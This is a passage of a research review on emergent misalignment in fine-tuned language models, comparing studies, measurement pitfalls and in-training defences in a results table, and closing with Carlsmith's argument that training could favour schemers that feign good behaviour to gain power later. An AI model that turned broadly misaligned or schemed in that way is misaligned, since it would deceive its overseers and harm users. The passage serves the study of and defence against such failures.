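In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a training run that would contradict the account by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset. They found no run that matched or lowered the training loss and was also better aligned on general questions.

Drake and Eberstadt's results fit it less well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on the insecure code. A rank-32 LoRA update made 3.4% of answers to general questions misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3%. They suggest that a small update has to reuse a harmful "persona" that the model already contains, while a full update has room to build a separate skill. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, made about 22% of answers misaligned.

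They also added an L2-SP penalty to full fine-tuning on the code. If the general solution needs a smaller change in weights than the narrow one, a stronger penalty on that change should favour it. But broad misalignment, the general behaviour, stayed at or below about 1% at every penalty strength, while the share of insecure code, the narrow behaviour, fell from 9.9% to zero. They did one run per setting on one dataset, and Turner and colleagues used medical advice instead of code, so both results may be correct.

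Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the learned rule is fully general. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured the distance between each test question and the average training question in the activations of the model before fine-tuning. Questions closer to the training average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as code, cut broad misalignment by 52.5% on average. On this evidence, the rule weakens with distance from the training data, which is more like ordinary generalisation than a switch to an evil character.

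Text length can distort measurements of misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment at once, but differences in response length explained most of this. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured rate. Small differences between studies therefore mean little, though these measurement effects would not explain a fall from 40% to zero.

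### What a penalty costs

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs a method that blocks broad misalignment without blocking legitimate lessons. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several on a model with 7 billion weights. They tested each one on bad medical advice and also on a harmless task, arithmetic in which the operators swap meanings. The figures are percentages from single runs:

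| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions | Correct answers, swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.75 | 51.73 | 30.00 |
| KL penalty | 1.58 | 35.77 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on change in activations | 20.21 | 51.27 | 29.40 |
| Adding an "evil" direction to activations during training | 0.17 | 29.67 | 34.88 |
| Mixing in 5% selected harmless examples | 1.48 | 52.35 | 36.14 |

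The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped operators at all. Kaczér and colleagues measured the divergence on the fine-tuning data, so the penalty opposed what the model was being trained to learn. Turner and colleagues had measured it on other topics, so their model could still learn from the medical data. This approach requires knowing in advance how far the learned behaviour should generalise. The harm also depends on the task, since the same penalty slightly improved a model's answers to questions in Faroese.

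Adding the "evil" direction works because training then pushes the weights less in that direction. It did badly in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 66% to 38% instead of rising to 91%. The mixed-in examples, which change the data instead of the preference, worked best overall. The researchers chose examples that the aligned model predicts much better than deliberately misaligned models do, so the general rule no longer fits the whole training set.

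### Would training favour deceptive models?

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines whether training could select a model that behaves well only to gain power later. Carlsmith argues that a wide range of long-term goals would give a capable model this motive, so many such models would score well in training, and some might have simpler goals than an honest model. But scheming takes extra reasoning, which training might penalise. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently capable, goal-directed models trained by standard methods. In the 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks cannot generalise, since most functions that fit the training data fail on new data. Defenders of the counting argument answer that one should weight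 each hypothesis by how readily training finds it. Whether training favours schemers is then an empirical question about inductive bias. The experiments on bad advice do not settle it, because training rewarded those models for misbehaving and they do so openly.
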